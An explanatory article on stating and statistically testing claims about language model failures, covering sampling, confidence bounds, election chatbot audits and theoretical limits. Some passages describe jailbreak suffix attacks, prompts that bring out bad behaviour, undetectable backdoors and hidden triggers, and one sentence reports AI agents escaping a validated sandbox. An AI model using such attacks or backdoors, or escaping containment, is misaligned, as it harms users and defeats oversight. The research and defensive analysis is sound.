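# Stating and Testing When a Language Model Fails

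## What a testable claim about model failure contains

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train these models further to answer questions and follow instructions, which produces chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models sometimes state falsehoods, help with crimes, or give advice that could injure the person who asked. Companies, regulators and journalists make statements about when and how often this happens. A failure claim is a statement that a given model, under given conditions, does or does not behave in a specified bad way.

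Claims about model failure are hard to check because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and even a large test covers a tiny share of the questions people might ask. Such a claim is testable only if it is bounded, meaning that its author has specified enough of the circumstances for a finite procedure to settle it. Most of what the author has to specify follows from how a model produces text.

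### How a model produces a response

A language model processes the user's text, called a prompt, as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The software around the model converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. These steps repeat with the longer text until the software draws a token that marks the end of the response or reaches a length limit.

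Decoding settings are the rules by which the software chooses each token. The best known is temperature, written T, which divides every score before the conversion. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Sampling at temperature T = 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, always takes the most probable token. Cut-offs remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

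The same model can fail at very different rates under different decoding settings. Suppose that after some harmful request a model gives 98% probability to a token that opens a refusal and 2% to a token that opens a compliant answer, and that the rest of the response follows from the opening. At temperature 1, one response in 50 is harmful. Temperature 0.5 squares the odds against a harmful response, from 49 to 1 to 2,401 to 1, so about one response in 2,400 is harmful. Temperature 2 reduces the odds to their square root, 7 to 1, so one response in eight is harmful. Under greedy decoding, or with a top-p of 0.95, the harmful response never appears.

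The example also explains how the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Each token depends on those before it, so one unlikely draw near the start can change the rest of the response. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, the five responses did not all get the same label on 23.6% of the requests.

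At temperature 0 they still disagreed on 5.1%, although greedy decoding should give the same response every time. Some of this disagreement is the labelling model's own inconsistency, as Larsen notes, and the rest comes from the computers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted by Willison (2025), identifies the main cause as variation in a server's load, which changes the number of requests the server processes together. That number affects rounding, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide which one is chosen. The paper shows that a common explanation, that graphics chips run many calculations in parallel and their rounding errors depend on the order, is incomplete. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that in 50 trials of the simplest test, the SGLang serving software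 produced three or four distinct outputs in its normal mode and one in its deterministic mode. In practice, therefore, greedy decoding guarantees the same output only on a system built to be deterministic.

### Which prompt arrives, and which response comes out

Chance affects the prompt as well as the response, because nobody knows which prompt a user will send. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) treat the two as separate axes of safety evaluation. They observe that most existing work varies the prompts but draws only one or a few responses to each.

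Keeping them apart takes two definitions. Let a judge be the person, rule or model that labels a response y to a prompt x as a failure, J(x, y) = 1, or not, J(x, y) = 0. The failure probability of a prompt is the chance that one sampled response to it is a failure:

f(x) = P[J(x, y) = 1], with y drawn from the model's responses to x.

Angell and colleagues call this quantity query risk. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, defines it in the same way and stresses that it depends on the input, the model and the decoding method together. Next, let D be a prompt distribution, meaning a specified rule for drawing prompts at random. The population failure rate is the average of f over that rule:

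F = Σ_x D(x) f(x).

Two models with the same population failure rate can behave quite differently for users. One model might fail 1% of the time on every prompt, while another always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have F = 1%. A user who sends the first model the same prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure. With the second model, repeating a prompt makes no difference, because the model either always fails on it or never does. A test that takes one response to each of many prompts cannot tell these models apart, because it estimates only F.

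A testable claim also states which responses it counts. Many products check a response before showing it, and Mohandas separates the failure rate among all the responses a model generates from the rate among those that pass the check. Suppose a model produces 1,000 responses, 50 of them harmful, and a filter blocks 40 of the harmful ones and 50 harmless ones. The failure rate is 5% among all generated responses and 1.1% (10 of 910) among those that users see.

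### Bounding a vague claim

The complaint that "the model gives bad advice to distressed users" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model has done this at least once, which a single bad answer would prove and no number of good answers could refute. It could also mean that the model does this regularly, in which case whoever makes the complaint has to say how often.

A testable claim includes the model's version, because developers update models without changing their names. It also includes the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation), the tools available to the model, such as web search, and the decoding settings. Outside testers cannot always choose these settings. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, states that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. For that model, a tester can write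 only "the provider's setting", and the claim applies only as long as the provider doesn't change it.

A testable claim about "distressed users" has to define them as a distribution of prompts. A tester might collect 20,000 opening messages that counsellors recognise as coming from people in distress, remove the names, and draw from the pool at random. The claim then covers only opening messages, and a model that responds well to those may still do badly forty messages into a conversation. The claim should also limit response length, because advice that starts well can turn bad later in the same response.

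Identifying "bad advice" requires a judge with a written rule. For example, two clinicians might mark a response as a failure if it discourages the person from seeking help or recommends something likely to cause injury. If the judge gives scores, the claim also needs a cut-off. Angell and colleagues used a model that scores harm from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would have given the same or higher rates. Judges also make mistakes, which distort any rate computed from their labels.

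What remains is "gives". The tester sets a tolerated rate, a number of samples and a level of confidence, and the developer's denial of the complaint might finally read:

> Model M fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 opening messages drawn at random from pool P. A response is a failure if either clinician marks it as one under rule R. The model is the 1 March version, run with system prompt S and no tools or filter, and sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off and at most 600 tokens. The test takes one response to each of 3,000 draws and supports this claim, at 95% confidence, if it finds no failures.

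If 3,000 independent draws produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is just under 1 in 1,000. A bound calculated this way lies above the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions. To show at the same confidence that the rate is above 1 in 1,000, the complainant needs at least seven failures in 3,000 draws. With one to six failures, neither claim is established. Mohandas allows for this outcome in a procedure for individual prompts, which ends in "feasible", "infeasible" or "undecided".

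Every item in the claim can change without the others, and the claim changes with it.

| Change to the claim | What the test then addresses |
|---|---|
| System prompt S now tells the model to offer a helpline number | A different product, for which the old result is at best a hint |
| Greedy decoding replaces temperature 1 | Whether the response built from the likeliest tokens is bad; a prompt that fails 2% of the time can count as safe |
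| Testers write prompts meant to provoke failure | Resistance to those prompts, with no bearing on how often ordinary users meet a failure |
| 3,000 responses to one message replace one response to each of 3,000 draws | The failure probability of that message alone |
| The limit rises from 600 to 2,000 tokens | Longer responses, with more room for a bad passage |
| Rule R also counts the omission of a helpline number | A wider class of failures, and a rate at least as high |
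| The tolerated rate drops to 1 in 100,000 | A claim that needs about 300,000 draws without a failure |
| Confidence rises to 99% | The same rate, at a cost of about 4,600 draws without a failure |

### The voting-logistics test

A dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026 concerned the first row of that table. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, commissioned a test of seven chatbots on voters' questions. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of answers on voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When asked about a congressional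 district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its API, which other software uses to send requests to a model, and that some of Claude's key safeguards may therefore not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface and found them similar.

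The objection doesn't affect the claim that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of these questions when the researchers used it through the API. It does affect claims about what voters see on Claude.ai. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), that site adds a system prompt with instructions on political neutrality, a banner that directs people with voting questions to the nonpartisan service TurboVote, and web search when the user has it turned on. In Anthropic's own test on more than 600 election prompts, two Claude models started a search 92% and 95% of the time. These rates are evidence that the search runs, but not that the resulting answers are right.

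The nonprofit's reply is appropriate because it tests the item in dispute, but how much it proves depends on the number of answers compared. With 50 answers from each interface and an error rate near one third, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 percentage points, so a "comparable" result would be compatible with a web version that is much better. The banner is a separate problem because it sits outside the generated text. A judge who reads only the text will find the same errors with or without the banner, but one who asks whether a voter would have missed the deadline might reach a different result when it is shown. The two sides could therefore disagree about the failure rate even if they agreed about every sentence Claude produced.

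In early 2024, election officials and researchers put voting questions to five models through their APIs and rated more than half of the responses inaccurate, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). Meta told Quartz that the study had "analyzed the wrong Meta product", since Llama 2 was a model for developers and the public used something else.

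Testers can prevent much of this by stating the limits of their tests. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) name the six models they tested in June 2026. They kept web search on and temperature at the providers' defaults, ran each prompt once, and chose ten states partly because voting rules there had changed or were in dispute. They warn that the API may lack safeguards that the consumer products have, and that their results reflect higher-risk states rather than the country. Their failure rate also depends heavily on how failure is defined. Of the English answers to ordinary voter questions, 29% were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, but the figure falls to 12% if incomplete answers don't count as failures.

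States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 responses to questions about three states, collected in January and February 2026 from the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. This result is compatible with the one-in-ten figure for ChatGPT in October, which comes from different questions, asked months later and marked by different people. Although the study found no factual errors, ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its lists for governor. Around 2 February, partway through the study, Google began to replace its written summaries for election questions with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which contain no statements about voting that could be wrong.

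## Which failure claims can be settled in theory

A single bad answer proves that a model can fail, but not that it fails often. The evidence that bears on a claim depends on its logical form, and most claims about model failure have one of four forms.

| Form | Example | What confirms it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | Some prompt makes the model give a wrong registration deadline | One prompt with a recorded wrong answer | A proof that covers every prompt, or a check of all of them |
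| Absence claim | No prompt makes the model give a wrong deadline | A proof that covers every prompt, or a check of all of them | One prompt with a recorded wrong answer |
| Rate claim | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to prompts from pool P contain a wrong deadline | Enough random draws with few enough failures, at a stated confidence | Enough random draws with too many failures, at a stated confidence |
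| Conditional claim | Wrong deadlines are more frequent when the voter writes in Spanish | Random draws with and without the condition, and a gap too large for chance | Random draws that rule out any gap above a stated size |

Existence and absence claims are opposites, so whatever confirms one refutes the other. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes an asymmetry between them in software security, where one working exploit proves a program unsafe but no list of passed tests proves it safe. Its example is an isolated test environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from it by combining previously unknown vulnerabilities.

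An existence claim has the form ∃w R(a, w), meaning that R(a, w) holds for some w. An absence claim has the form ∀w ¬R(a, w), meaning that R(a, w) holds for no w. R has to be a check that always finishes. For a language model, a is the model with its settings, w is a prompt together with a random seed, and R(a, w) holds if the judge marks the resulting response as a failure.

Rate claims and conditional claims are statistical. No single response settles them, and a test always leaves some chance of error, which the tester chooses in advance. A conditional claim needs two prompt distributions, one that meets the condition and one that doesn't. The claim can be true even if the model usually succeeds under the condition and sometimes fails elsewhere. One failure in Spanish, however striking, therefore proves the existence claim that the model can fail, but not that it fails more often in Spanish.

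### Why "never" gives way to a threshold

An absence claim about a model that samples at a positive temperature is usually false, however well the developer trained the model. The conversion from scores to probabilities uses the exponential function, which is never zero, so every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability at every step. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a product of positive numbers is positive. Any harmful text that fits within the length limit is therefore a possible response to every prompt, including "good morning". If each of its 200 tokens has a probability of one in ten million, the text has a probability of 10^-1400. Nobody will ever see it, yet the absence claim is false. (Real computers round the smallest probabilities to zero, which makes some texts impossible, but not in a way that a developer can use.)

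With a cut-off such as top-k or top-p, an absence claim about a single prompt can be true, because a response is possible only if every one of its tokens survives the cut-off at its step. Under greedy decoding on a deterministic system, one run settles the claim. But with a top-k of 40 and a limit of 600 tokens, a tester would have to follow up to 40^600, or about 10^961, possible responses. A cut-off does not help much with claims about all prompts, because it removes harmful tokens only where they are unlikely, and a different prompt can make them likely, for instance by asking the model to repeat a text that contains them.

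Evaluators therefore replace zero with a threshold ε, so the absence claim becomes "no prompt has a failure probability above ε". A tester can refute it by finding a prompt whose failure probability exceeds ε, and can show this by running the prompt repeatedly or by adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses that a search finds. The choice of ε depends on how the model is used. A service that answers ten requests a second handles about 315 million a year, so a failure rate of 3 in a billion means roughly one failure a year.

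Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, also recommend thresholds, but their reason is that for some rules no filter can be perfect. They say a rule against outputs with a certain meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate, as well as the distribution of use and the adversary for which that rate holds.

### What a length limit changes

Amer and colleagues consider a model that can output every finite string, and a filter that must block every output a rule forbids and pass every output it permits. They prove that such a filter exists exactly when the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always determines in finite time whether an output breaks it. If such a filter exists, the rule must be decidable, because an algorithm can check any string by searching through prompts and seeds until the model produces it, which must happen eventually,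 and then seeing whether the filter blocks it.

An algorithm can check whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever perform a harmful action. A program can run any computation first and act harmfully only if that computation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can predict for all programs whether they will end. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends a related result, the Rice–Shapiro theorem, to behaviour that an outside observer can see. Roughly, a procedure can confirm a property in every case where it holds only if some finite piece of behaviour is enough to establish it. A single harmful action is enough to establish that a program is harmful, but harmlessness can't be established this way because a program that has behaved well so far may still do harm later.

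Kang and Kim consider a program that proposes candidate exploits, checks each one and stops after a set number. If the underlying question is undecidable, the program wrongly reports "no exploit" in infinitely many cases, however good its proposals are.

These theorems constrain real models less than they may seem to. They concern perfect accuracy on infinitely many strings, and Amer and colleagues stress that they give no lower bound on how often a filter errs in ordinary use. For any probability distribution over outputs, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted. Claims about error rates therefore remain open to testing. The theorem about perfect filters also does not apply if outputs have a maximum length. The forbidden outputs are then finite in number, so a table listing them all would be a perfect filter, though perhaps nobody knows how to write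 it.

If the length of the prompt is also limited, an absence claim is a finite question, but there can be far too many prompts to test. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 positions gives 100,000^20 = 10^100 prompts. A computer that had tried a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^26.

An algorithm might avoid trying every prompt by reasoning about the network's structure instead. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied how hard it is to determine whether any input makes a transformer encoder give a specified output. Encoders are related to chat models but process text without generating a continuation. The question is undecidable for encoders as theorists usually define them. It becomes decidable when the encoder calculates with numbers of fixed width, as physical computers do. In some of these cases it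 is still NEXPTIME-hard, so the running time of any general algorithm must grow faster than every polynomial in the size of the problem. This hardness result describes the worst case over networks, and a particular network may be easier.

In practice, testers search for a bad prompt and report that they failed to find one. The strength of that evidence depends on how they searched. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked Llama 3 8B behind a filter that rejects unnatural-looking text. Their attack adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and changes it step by step until the model complies. Optimising the string against the model and filter together succeeded on 88% of requests within 100 steps and 99.3% within 500. Optimising it against the model alone succeeded on only 8% within 100 steps. A tester who had run only this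 weaker attack would have concluded that the filter stops more than 90% of attacks.

### Failures that later output cannot undo

Some failures are easier to check because they are irreversible, meaning that whenever the judge marks a partial output s as a failure, it also marks every continuation of s as one. Amer and colleagues use this property to define the rules that a monitor can enforce on a running program, requiring a set of bad action sequences to contain every extension of its members. Printing a password and deleting a file are irreversible failures. A wrong deadline that the model corrects two sentences later is a reversible failure if the judge's rule concerns the complete response. Omitting a helpline number is also reversible, because the last sentence can still supply it.

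If a failure is irreversible, a tester can stop generating as soon as it occurs and count the response as a failure. Probabilities also take less work to calculate. Suppose a model opens its response with a certain eight-token phrase 0.3% of the time, and that phrase is already a failure. The tester then knows that the prompt's failure probability is at least 0.3% without checking any of the 10^2960 ways to fill the remaining 592 positions of a 600-token response. Raising the length limit cannot lower the probability of an irreversible failure, but it can raise or lower the probability of a failure that later text can repair.

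Irreversibility also makes prevention possible, because a monitor can act before the last step. If the failure is a specified action, such as a command that deletes files, a monitor that observes every action and can stop each one can block all such actions and no others. This doesn't extend to actions that are harmful only because of their content. If the monitor detects that an agent is saving a file, it still has to determine whether the file contains a harmful program, which is the same problem a perfect filter faces.

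### Rare triggers and random tests

Suppose that a model behaves well except on a fraction e of prompts, its triggers, where it always fails. One random test prompt misses the triggers with probability 1 − e. If the tester draws n prompts independently, the probabilities multiply, and all n miss with probability

(1 − e)^n.

For e = 10^-6 and n = 10,000, the chance of a miss is 0.990, so the model passes the whole test 99 times in 100. To cut that chance to 5%, the tester needs about ln(20)/e draws, or three million. If triggers cause a failure only with probability q, eq replaces e and the test needs even more draws. With e = 0.001, ln(20)/e gives the 3,000 draws in the earlier claim about model M.

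The test of 10,000 prompts is sound evidence for the rate claim that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts from the distribution tested. But users may send prompts from a different distribution, in which triggers are common. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a model that developers test on text with hardly any toxic language, but that some customers then use with almost entirely toxic text.

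Let δ be the share of triggers among users' prompts, and let L be the difference in failure rate between triggers and other prompts. Compare the model with a safe one that behaves identically on everything except triggers. Their failure rates in use differ by at least δL. With probability (1 − e)^n, no test prompt is a trigger, and the test gives the tester no way to tell the models apart. The tester's estimate is then off by at least δL/2 for one of them. If a coin toss decides which model the tester has received, the estimate is on the wrong side half the time, which gives an average error of at least

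(δL/4)(1 − e)^n.

This is about 2.5 percentage points when 10% of users' prompts contain triggers, L = 1 and the tester uses the test above. The result assumes that the tester sees only outputs and has no sample of users' prompts. Having such a sample removes the difficulty, because 29 random draws from users' prompts would include a trigger 95% of the time.

A tester can also choose each prompt based on earlier answers. Srivastava proves a bound for this case too, (eL/4)(1 − ne), by scattering the triggers at random so that every new prompt has the same chance e of hitting one, however the tester picks it. Triggers scattered this way are as rare in use as in testing, so the bound contains e instead of δ and the guaranteed error is tiny. Accidental triggers probably have more structure, such as a shared topic or phrase, and a near miss may produce a slightly odd answer that the tester can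 use to choose the next prompt. Srivastava leaves open whether choosing prompts adaptively helps in such cases.

Cryptography, however, can hide triggers that are planted deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company can add a check that treats part of each application as a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. The company can then sell applicants a small change to their data, such as the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original,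 even with access to the classifier's full code. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography relies on them.

Someone who reads the code might still notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues give another construction that hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It covers only two simple kinds of network, and it depends on the difficulty of lattice problems for one and sparse principal component analysis for the other. All of this requires a malicious trainer, and the proofs concern classifiers, not chat models. In a related construction by Srivastava, whoever deploys the model holds the key. This construction must also assume that the tester cannot run the model's internal check separately, because anyone who could would be able to build triggers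 at once. Digital signatures avoid this weakness because someone who can verify a signature still can't forge one.

If a model comes from an untrusted trainer, no feasible amount of testing can support a claim that a failure is absent. Testing can still support claims about failure rates on ordinary prompts, because valid signatures hardly ever occur by accident.

### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

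A model can have triggers that nobody planted. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋, with weight α, and a well-behaved component P₊, with weight 1 − α. Safety training may make α minute. A prompt s changes the weights by Bayes' rule, so that the odds of bad to good become

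[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

If the attacker writes text of the kind that P₋ would produce, each sentence multiplies these odds. Wolf and colleagues assume that the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) grows on average by more than β per sentence. After m sentences the odds are then roughly αe^(βm), which overtakes any fixed value however small α is. Their theorem says that a prompt of

m = (1/β) (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

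sentences exists that brings the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad component's. From experiments on Meta's LLaMA models they estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With log(1/α) = 20, which puts α at about two in a billion, β = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 2.6 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence.

Wolf and colleagues also tried this on Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a second copy to behave badly, as a stand-in for P₋, and prompted the chat model with its output. The chat model lost its good behaviour after about three sentences, the number the theory predicted.

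Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two others, but the theorem assumes a bad component that stays bad after every possible prompt and keeps diverging from the good one with each sentence. A model that gives every string positive probability doesn't necessarily have such a component. The experiment used a stand-in because nobody can extract the true components from a real model. The result also requires a long enough prompt. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, though a three-sentence limit would make most chatbots useless.

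### A bound that holds for every prompt

In that argument, the prompt works by changing which continuations the model finds likely. A check that never receives the prompt can't be influenced this way, and Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) use such a check to derive a provable bound in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*. They aim to keep a chatbot on its subject, so that users can't get a medical assistant, for example, to advise on tax fraud.

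The system uses two models. L is a capable general model that receives the prompt x and proposes a response y. G is a small guide model, trained only on text from the intended domain, which assigns a probability G(y) to the response without access to the prompt. If y has N tokens, the system accepts it only when

log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN,

where k sets how strict the check is. After a rejection L proposes again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

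Let M(y | x) be the probability that the whole system returns y. If y fails the check on prompt x, M(y | x) is zero. If y passes, the inequality can be rearranged to L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y). Each attempt returns y with probability at most L(y | x), and there are at most T attempts, so

M(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the bound holds for every prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Suppose that k = 5 and T = 1, and that the guide model assigns a 50-token text about tax fraud an average probability of 2^-8 per token. The system returns that text with probability at most 2^(250 − 400) = 2^-150, or about 7 × 10^-46. If the guide model's average were 2^-4 per token, the bound would be 2^50, which is no restriction. When an attacker asks the system to repeat a forbidden sentence, the system rejects the sentence because the request makes it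 very likely under L.

Emde and colleagues call a bound on the probability of one response an atomic certificate. A domain certificate applies the same bound, ε, to every response in a forbidden set. They tested the method on medical questions, with Llama 3 8B as the general model, a guide model of 184 million parameters, and non-medical question answering as the forbidden domain. To achieve a certificate at ε = 10^-5, the system had to reject 15% of legitimate answers. Accuracy on a medical benchmark, counting rejected answers as wrong, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and to 47.7% with a stricter certificate at ε = 10^-10.

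The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden response separately, while a developer usually cares about the probability of getting any of them. Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that receives ten requests a second and can tolerate one response from a forbidden list per year, and suggest ε of about 10^-9. If the list has 10,000 entries, their total probability could still be as high as 10^-5, which would mean some 3,000 such responses a year. The bound is much weaker for the full forbidden set. With k = 5 and T = 1, the total for 50-token responses is bounded only by 2^250, about 2 × 10^75, times the probability that the guide model gives to all forbidden responses of that length together. Nobody can list that set, so in practice Emde and colleagues check ε on a finite sample of forbidden responses and treat the result as an approximation for the rest.

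The guide model also cannot account for which question a response answers. "Once a year" is a reasonable reply to a question about tax returns, but a tax chatbot could give the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower. The method doesn't distinguish good medical advice from bad either. A small guide model may rate two sentences with opposite meanings as equally medical, and the certificate then permits both.

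### Smoothing, and the cost of averaging

Randomised smoothing gives another kind of guarantee, which covers small changes to a given prompt. Chen and colleagues apply it to safety detectors, which label prompts as harmful before the main model answers. They turned to proof because their attacks had stopped being informative. The attack that had defeated almost every fixed defence was much less successful against defences that randomly alter the prompt, where measured robustness was 62% to 88%. They doubt those figures because an attacker who can add 20 tokens can change what a request appears to mean. They suspect that the randomness only made the attack's search harder.

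Let f(z) be 1 if the detector labels the text z as harmful and 0 otherwise. Smoothing replaces the detector's verdict on a prompt x with its average verdict on random alterations of x,

g(x) = E[f(z)], with z drawn at random from the altered versions of x.

The simplest case hides each token independently with probability r. Suppose that an attacker replaces d tokens of x to make x′. Whenever the random process hides all d of them, which happens with probability r^d, what remains of the two prompts is identical and the detector gives the same verdict on both. So the averages can differ by at most 1 − r^d:

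g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − r^d).

With r = 0.9 and g(x) = 0.95, the average is at least 0.54 after five tokens are replaced and at least 0.48 after six. A system that blocks prompts with an average of 0.5 or more will therefore provably still block this one after any five replacements. However, the detector must recognise harmful requests with nine tenths of the words missing. Chen and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by computing the worst detector consistent with the observed average, and they also cover alterations that swap tokens for random ones. On a standard set of harmful requests, with random swaps, they certify a GPT-4o detector against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. For a Llama 3 8B detector, they certify against an average of 6.41 replaced tokens when the attacker can change only a padded stretch at the end of the prompt.

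Nobody can compute g(x) exactly, because there are too many altered versions to run. A tester estimates it from random samples and uses a lower confidence bound, typically from a Clopper–Pearson interval. A million samples per prompt give the average to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Since each sample requires a run of the detector, a set of just 50 prompts needs 50 million runs, and the certificates cover only those prompts. The product also has to average over many altered copies. If it runs the detector on only one, a certificate at the 0.5 threshold guarantees only that it catches the attack at least half the time.

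The certificate also covers at most two replaced tokens, so it doesn't apply if an attacker rewords the whole request, translates it or adds a paragraph. Nor does it cover the 20-token string that Chen and colleagues used in their own attacks. The guarantee concerns only the detector's label, so if the detector already labels a harmful request harmless, there is no correct label to certify. It also doesn't cover what the main model writes once a prompt has passed.

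## From observed counts to statements about failure rates

Few claims about a language model have been proved for every prompt. For most of the rest, a tester draws a sample, counts the failures and infers a failure rate. Even a sample with no failures is compatible with a failure rate above zero.

### No failures in n trials

Suppose that a model fails with probability p on every trial and that the trials are independent. All n trials are then clean with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

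(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n once n exceeds 50 or so. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

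After 300 clean trials the bound is 0.994%, which supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1% (the minimum is 299 trials). Supporting the claim that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, or five weeks of testing at one prompt per second.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the bound to public sets of test prompts, treating each prompt as an independent trial. If a model fails on none of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. With no failures on the largest set Kaur reviews, which has 2,100 items, the bound is 0.14%. A model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts would still pass all of AdvBench 59% of the time. Kaur therefore wants laboratories to publish the bound instead of stating that they observed no harmful outputs.

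### When some trials fail

An interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 also handles non-zero counts. For k failures in n trials it runs from p_L to p_U, the solutions of

Σ_{i=k}^{n} C(n, i) p_L^i (1 − p_L)^(n−i) = α/2,

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) p_U^i (1 − p_U)^(n−i) = α/2,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. At a true rate of p_L, a count of k or more has a chance of 2.5%. At p_U, a count of k or fewer does. If k is zero, p_L is zero.

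Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a reference refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate of such responses.

This interval splits the 5% error between its two ends, so after a run with no failures its upper end is about 3.7/n. For 300 trials that is 1.2%, which is too high to support a claim of "below 1%". Such a claim needs only the upper end, so the tester may put the whole 5% there, as the zero-failure bound does. But the tester has to choose between the two-sided interval and the one-sided bound before the test, and state which one the report uses.

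The same equations help to plan a test. Recall the claim that model M fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 opening messages, which 3,000 draws support if none fails. A model that fails on 1 in 2,000 satisfies the claim comfortably, yet it has only a 22% chance of a clean run. A larger test can allow some failures and still keep the one-sided error at 5%:

| Failures allowed | Draws | Chance that a model with a rate of 1 in 2,000 passes |
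|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,600 | 56% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% |

Comparing two models also takes many prompts. According to Kaur, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails on 0.5% of prompts and the other on 1%.

Clopper–Pearson intervals also work for repeated responses to a single prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports intervals computed from only 1,000 generated tokens per setting. The lower bound was always zero and the upper bound ranged from 3.8% to 28%, which is why very small probabilities call for rare-event estimation.

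### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence level describes the procedure, which produces an upper bound below the true failure rate in at most 5% of repetitions. It does not mean that any particular bound has a 95% chance of being correct.

Suppose 10,000 models all fail on 2% of prompts, and each is tested on 300 prompts. The probability that a model has no failures in its test is 0.98^300, or 0.23%, so about 23 models pass and their developers announce failure rates below 1%. Errors occur in far fewer than the 5% of tests that the procedure allows, but all 23 announcements are false. If the 10,000 models had instead failed on one prompt in a million, nearly all would have passed and every announcement would have been true. The share of announcements that are true therefore depends on which models people test, and can't be determined from the confidence level.

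Arawjo's post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) calls this distinction pedantic and largely irrelevant to practical decisions. That is fair for a benchmark score near 70%, where the two readings give nearly the same numbers, but less so for a safety test with no observed failures, where a reader's prior view of the model can matter more than the test. The post mainly criticizes a larger error. Many AI laboratories draw error bars that extend one standard error on each side, which corresponds to about 68% confidence, and readers tend to treat them as near certainty.

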